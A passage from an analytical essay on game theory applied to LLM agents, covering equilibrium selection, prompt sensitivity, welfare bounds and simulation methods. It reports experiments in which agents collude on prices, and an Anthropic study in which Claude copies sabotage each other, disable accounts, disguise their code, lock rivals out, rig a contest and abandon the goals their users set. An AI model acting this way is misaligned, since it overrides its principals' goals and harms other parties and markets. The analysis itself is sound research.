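where πᵢ is the agent's own profit, the sums run over the other agents j, θ is the weight on their profits, and γ is the weight on producing similar amounts. The first agent's cut to 4 against an output of 5 corresponds to θ = 0.4, while full cooperation corresponds to θ = 1. However, each round supplies one choice from which to infer two weights. The formula can therefore fit many patterns of play after the fact, and it would need to predict choices in new games before we could rely on it.

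### Small changes to the prompt

Equilibrium analysis depends on actions, information and payoffs, so rewording the instructions without changing these should make no difference. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), where GPT-4 agents set prices in a market based on the one used by Calvano and colleagues.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that instructed agents to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion. The first included a warning not to undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but higher with the first. A firm could therefore make its market less competitive by choosing a phrase that sounds like ordinary business advice. The researchers also found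 that the agents' concerns about price wars contributed to the high prices.

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change a game's equilibria. But when Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, they found that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*). Cooperation also differed between the English and Vietnamese versions, sometimes by as much as it differed between models.

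A persona (a description of who the agent is supposed to be) can have an even larger effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. Each agent chose once between two actions. In 12 scenarios, the payoffs made it an equilibrium for the industrialist to pollute and the others to do nothing about it. In the other 41, the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium.

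Agents with personas almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they were given the full payoff table. With the table but no personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad take this as evidence that the Qwen models follow payoffs once the personas are removed. But a model that followed payoffs should also have reached the equilibrium often in the green scenarios. Without personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached it there in 96 per cent of runs when it had to infer the payoffs from the story, but in only 17 per cent when it was given the payoff table. The table may have pushed the model towards selfish-sounding actions whether or not they gave it a higher payoff.

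The experiment also can't show how personas affect equilibrium selection in a game like the stag hunt. In each scenario, only one of the two outcomes was an equilibrium, so the personas determined whether the agents reached it. The games lasted one round and the models were small, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would keep to its persona after losing money for fifty rounds.

### Do the agents look ahead?

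The working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studies Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round public goods game, each of four players received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a player got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed.

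People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less over time. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Average contributions rose slightly for models of every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. None of the 360 combinations of model size, prompt and other settings reproduced the human decline.

The largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when told that the game would continue with some probability than when told that it had a fixed length, which is the direction repeated-game theory predicts. But telling the model that it was in the last round made almost no difference, even though it had nothing left to gain from cooperating. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game, retrieve an associated level of reasoning, and keep to that level.

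The results support the claim that the models don't adapt much within a game, but fit level-k reasoning less well. Contributing nothing is the best reply to any belief about the other players, so a player at any level above 0 who cares only about money should contribute nothing. Teo also had the models play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. Larger models generally guessed lower, as if they reasoned further, but the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, higher than the 33.33 that one step of reasoning from 50 would give. It may have taken two steps from 100, the top of the range, since two thirds of two thirds of 100 is 44.44.

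Stronger models seem to adjust their play to the last round. Huynh and colleagues found that their agents moved towards defection near the end of games of known length. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in the Cournot game. Teo also reports a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models that cooperated in a finite game switched to defection in its last round. Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games, and the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least. So far, the stronger models play more like experienced people than like players who reason back from the last round to the first.

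### Partners who play differently

In most of these experiments, an agent's partners were copies of itself. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of partners in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, where models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but when a partner defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game.

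GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes. Against a program that alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its own favourite. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, this earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5 per round, while alternating with the program would earn an average of 2. GPT-4 could predict the program's next move when asked, but it didn't act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues made it state a prediction before choosing, it began to alternate too. The same kind of prompt improved coordination with people.

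Kang's predict-first method comes from this study. With Qwen 3.5, the method was enough to reach some equilibrium but almost never enough to stay on the cooperative path described in the prompt. Predicting the next move helps an agent follow a partner's pattern, but sustaining cooperation requires it to consider how its own choice will affect later rounds.

Larger populations can develop conventions that nobody chose. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents gained if they chose the same name and lost if they chose different ones. The agents remembered only their own recent interactions, yet whole populations came to use the same name.

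Any of the names would have worked as a convention, so the payoffs gave no reason to prefer one. But populations settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. Small differences in how agents respond to early successes and failures can add up in a population, so testing one agent at a time would miss part of what determines the convention. A committed minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention. The share of the population needed ranged from a few per cent to more than half, depending on the model and the convention.

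### How comparable are the results?

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their disagreements to any one cause:

| | Models | What the prompt supplied | Rounds | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kang** | Qwen 3.5-27B | Strategy menu, sometimes a named path | At least 200 | Copies |
| **Yao and colleagues** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A goal, sometimes advice on cooperating | 10 | Copies |
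| **Deshpande and Jacobson** | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Market history without the formula | Up to 300 | Copies and programs |
| **Fish and colleagues** | GPT-4 | Two versions of the profit goal | 300 | Copies |
| **Manoranjan and Gaikwad** | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral | Personas and payoffs, each optional | 1 | Copies |
| **Teo** | Qwen 2.5 | Neutral, cooperative or competitive wording | 1 or 10 | Copies |
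| **Huynh and colleagues** | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large | Neutral labels in two languages | 10 | Copies |
| **Akata and colleagues** | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others | Rules, sometimes a request to predict | 10 | Other models, programs, people |
| **Ashery and colleagues** | Llama models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rewards for matching | Many | Copies |

Kang's agents defected when they had no planner, while Gemini cooperated in the Cournot game. Differences in the models or prompts could explain this, as could Kang's switching off the model's reasoning. An experiment that changed one of these at a time could show which of them matter.

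Among the studies in the table, only those by Kang and by Yao and colleagues used models released in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro held back output, as GPT-4 had, and cooperated less near the end, as the GPT-4o generation had. Kang's results partly repeat Akata and colleagues' finding that predicting first helps. The findings on pricing prompts, personas, languages and conventions come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are weaker evidence about current systems. Newer models also don't necessarily play closer to equilibrium. GPT-4 found the Cournot equilibrium against a fixed opponent more reliably than the later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did, although each model was run only three times.

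Testing copies of the same agent together may make cooperation look easier than it is. Two copies with the same prompt are likely to interpret the game the same way and try similar things at similar times. For the same reason, Q-learners that shared one table could escape mutual defection together, while separately trained Hanabi players did badly with each other. If firms buy agents from different developers and write their own prompts, those agents would be more like the Hanabi players.

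## What can be forecast without knowing which equilibrium will be played?

When firms buy agents from different developers, an analyst may be unable to tell which equilibrium those agents will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Some forecasts hold in every equilibrium, so the analyst can make them without knowing which one the agents will reach.

### Bounds that hold in every equilibrium

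In the running prisoner's dilemma, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If δ is below 0.5, no equilibrium contains a round in which both players are certain to cooperate, however they reward and punish each other. In such a round, each player could gain 2 by defecting, so each must expect to lose at least 2 later, after discounting, by doing so. From the next round on, the two players together earn at most 6 per round, and each can guarantee themselves 1, so together they can lose at most 4 per round. After discounting, these losses total at most 4δ/(1 − δ), which is less than the combined gain of 4 if δ is below 0.5.

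When δ is above 0.5, players can cooperate in equilibrium, but theory doesn't predict that they will. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ, so the players' combined payoff can be anything from 2 to 6 per round.

*Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best outcome that a benevolent dictator could impose. In the prisoner's dilemma the total payoffs are 2 and 6, a factor of 3. In other games the gap is much smaller. Suppose many drivers can take either a motorway, which always takes 60 minutes, or a back road, which takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the back road and needs 60 minutes. A benevolent dictator would send half of them each way, for an average of 45 minutes, so the equilibrium is worse by a factor of 1.33.

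*Learning in Games* (2016) gives 1.33 as the bound for a whole class of such traffic games, and 2.5 for games in which each driver is large enough to affect the others. The proof relies on a property called smoothness. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the planner's outcome. Imagine that each player in turn switches alone from s to their part of s*, and add up the costs that the switching players would face. The game is smooth if, for some numbers λ and μ, this sum is never more than λC(s*) + μC(s). In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so

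C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and therefore C(s) ≤ λC(s*)/(1 − μ).

With λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, the factor is 4/3. The proof uses only the fact that no player would do better with one particular fixed action. No-regret learners satisfy this condition on average, so the bound also applies to them, even if their play never converges. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) makes this argument for repeated auctions. For first-price auctions the bound is 1.58, so bidders achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible total value.

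These guarantees don't cover agents that use threats. Work and Sabotage has an efficient equilibrium when played once, but patient players who repeat it can average payoffs close to 0, so no finite bound holds. An analyst applying a price-of-anarchy result to learning agents therefore needs to know whether they respond to each other's past behaviour.

### Directions of change

In games with strategic complementarities, where players want to do more when others do more, we can forecast how a change will affect play without knowing where play started.

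Suppose one firm runs a payment system and five others decide whether to join. Every firm in the system earns 10 for each other firm in it, and joining costs the five firms 9, 22, 37, 38 and 55. If we start with only the firm that runs the system and let others join as long as it is profitable, we reach the smallest equilibrium, which has two firms. If we start with all six and let firms leave when their costs exceed their earnings, we reach the largest, which has five. If the benefit rises from 10 to 12 per firm, the same procedures give three and six. Membership therefore rises by one, whichever equilibrium the firms were in.

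Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that in games with strategic complementarities, a change that makes higher actions more attractive never lowers the smallest or the largest equilibrium. They also showed that a wide range of learning rules lead players to the region between those two equilibria.

The forecast applies to one group of firms over time but can fail in comparisons between groups. A market where the benefit is 12 may remain at three firms while a market where it is 10 has five. In this example, the choice of equilibrium matters three times as much as the change in the benefit.

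### Estimating a payoff table by simulation

In many real markets, nobody can write down the payoffs. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of this work. The analyst chooses a manageable set of strategies, each of which can be a complete program for playing a long game. The analyst runs combinations of these strategies many times, enters the average results in a payoff table and solves the resulting game. The analyst then searches for a new strategy that does well against the solution, adds it to the table and repeats the process.

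In the survey's main example, three bidders take part in three auctions, one after another. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what they have already won, and bids 30, 50 or 70 per cent of that amount. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, a bidder's average profits were:

| Own bid | Others both bid 30% | Others both bid 50% | Others both bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
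| **30%** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **50%** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **70%** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

The only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30 per cent. But if all three bid 50 per cent, a bidder gains only 0.1 by switching to 30 per cent, so a slightly larger sampling error would have made bidding 50 per cent look like a second equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues tested how common such errors are in 100 random auction games. With 100 simulations per combination, they found many spurious equilibria, which steadily disappeared as they increased the number of simulations to 1,000.

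Under the standard bounds, halving this error takes about four times as many simulations. If every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, then in every true equilibrium nobody appears to gain more than 2ε by deviating. Conversely, if nobody appears to gain more than 2ε, nobody can really gain more than 4ε. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of players, from 91 for two interchangeable players with 13 strategies each to 646,646 for ten.

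More simulations can't correct for strategies that are missing from the table. In the survey's example, the analyst adds four strategies one at a time. A player in the full game could gain 3, 4 and 5 by deviating from the equilibria of the first three tables, so the answer gets worse until the analyst adds the fourth strategy. Most of these tables also leave out the order of moves, so an analyst can't use subgame perfection to remove empty threats.

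The estimated game can have several equilibria too. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, estimated payoff tables for pricing agents that had finished training and then met unfamiliar competitors. Each strategy combined a trained policy with a rule for adapting it during play. When both firms had the same costs, the game had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices for every type of agent they tested, including Q-learners and language models. This shows only that firms could rationally choose colluding agents. When costs differed, letting firms choose their strategies rationally greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners.

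An analyst can also forecast the effects of a change by re-estimating the table under different conditions. In a study that the survey describes, Xintong Wang and colleagues solved 36 versions of a simulated financial market, with and without a trader who manipulates prices, and compared the results on price accuracy and traders' welfare.

These tables quickly go out of date for language models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses payoffs from about 80,000 simulated games between 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since released several generations of models that the table doesn't include.

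### When simulations stop matching reality

A simpler method is to run the agents in a realistic setting and record what they do. The analyst doesn't have to solve a game, and if the agents tend towards one equilibrium, the simulation will show which. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches the setting where the agents will be used.

Forecasts of cooperation depend heavily on which model is playing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In single-round games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas. The five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used extended reasoning, so a forecast based on GPT-4o would have been badly wrong about them.

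A behavioural model fitted to one agent may also predict the wrong direction of change for another. In a single prisoner's dilemma, quantal response predicts more defection when all payoffs are multiplied by ten, because a player then loses more by cooperating. Huynh and colleagues saw this pattern in Mistral Large over ten rounds, but GPT-4o became more selfish when they made the payoffs smaller. With the smallest payoffs and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the units and maximised the penalties it was supposed to minimise.

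Simulations of famous games are especially hard to generalise from. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models without special training retrieve memorised actions for games with familiar names. The same model might act differently in a purchasing system that has the same payoffs but no familiar name.

Agents in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments cooperated much less when they changed partners. When they repeatedly played the same partner, they achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. When they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, the figure fell to 32 per cent. It was 23 per cent when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, although in theory this extra information makes it easier to punish the right agents. Lowering the chance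 of another round increased cooperation between changing partners, the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

Simulations that use copies of one model can understate how much real agents vary. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 copies of a model began building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. Such a simulation could predict a sudden collapse that a mixture of agents would avoid.

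### Changing the rules

Someone who controls the rules can try to remove the bad equilibria. In a single prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. We can forecast it without knowing the players' patience or their beliefs about each other, but we must know the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator were really worth 6 before the payment, it would still earn 3.5 afterwards.

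The selection problem returns if the players must first agree to this contract. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse and defect, since one player's signature has no effect without the other's. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and sufficiently detailed reputations can each support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. Some other kinds of contract exclude inefficient outcomes but can divide the gains very unequally.

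A mediator can choose actions for the players who delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 3 against a player who delegates, while defecting earns 1, and the two choices earn the same against a player who doesn't delegate. Both players defecting without delegating is therefore still an equilibrium, but trembling-hand perfection rules it out, because delegating is never worse than defecting and is better if the other player delegates.

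A mediator who can only recommend actions has less influence. In the battle of the sexes, following a public coin toss is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the coin and always choosing A. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no recommendation to cooperate can work.

Tewolde and colleagues had the language models design their own mediators and contracts and vote on them. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. For the second column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common:

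| | Equal mix of six models | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No change to the rules** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

The theorem treats these three mechanisms alike, so it can't explain the differences in the first column. The second column gives a more hopeful forecast, but it assumes that users switch to whichever of these six models earns the most and that no new model arrives. Models may also fail to take the better action even when they identify it. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified the dominant action and then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

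An analyst can test a rule by simulation before anyone adopts it. Wellman and colleagues describe a trading tournament in which agents bought too many supplies. Researchers re-estimated the game for a range of storage costs and found that higher costs would reduce the purchases, but that no reasonable cost would solve the problem.

A rule can also fail because the agents find another way to the same outcome. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices for a product that cost each of them the same amount. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Even without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

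### When the analyst has written down the wrong game

All these methods can give the wrong answer if the analyst is mistaken about who the players are, what they can do or what they want.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies populations in which people follow the advice of a few language models, which makes the models the players. Suppose one model advises a share p of the population, tries to maximise its users' average payoff, and knows that people meet at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If it tells all its users to cooperate, they average at least 3p, because they get 3 whenever they meet each other. If it tells them all to defect, they average at most p + 5(1 − p), because they get 1 when they meet each other and at most 5 when they meet anyone else. When p is above 5/7, telling them all to defect can't be its best advice, whatever the other models recommend. An analyst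 who treated each person as a separate player would predict defection with certainty.

The payoffs may also be wrong, for example because agents care about each other's results. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) derives welfare bounds for partly altruistic players, so an analyst can check how much a forecast depends on assuming that agents are selfish. Actions missing from the analyst's description of the game are harder to deal with, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows.

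Anthropic ran an experiment 120 times per model. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked for four hours on the same Python software. Each copy had instructions to translate it into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. An analyst might describe this as a contest in which each agent either insists on its own language or gives way. If endless conflict is worse than giving way, the pure equilibria are those in which one agent insists and the other two give way.

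The agents did much more than insist or give way. Whichever model was used, they soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others the agents agreed to a truce, often removing their harmful code and asking a human to decide.

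How the conflict ended depended strongly on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours. But the more capable models weren't always more peaceful, since Mythos agents often locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. These figures come from copies of one model working on one task, so we can't use them to predict what would happen between, say, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6.

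In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents invented their own selection rule. They held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the goals their users had set. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. An analyst whose model let agents only insist or give way could not have forecast this outcome, even with a perfect theory of equilibrium selection.

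We can't tell which game agents are playing just from a record of them overwriting each other's code. The tasks in *CooperBench* (2026) also make coding agents change the same parts of a program, but the features they add are compatible, so all the agents can succeed if they coordinate. Telling those agents about each other's plans could solve the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, someone would still have to choose the language even if the agents knew everything about each other's plans.
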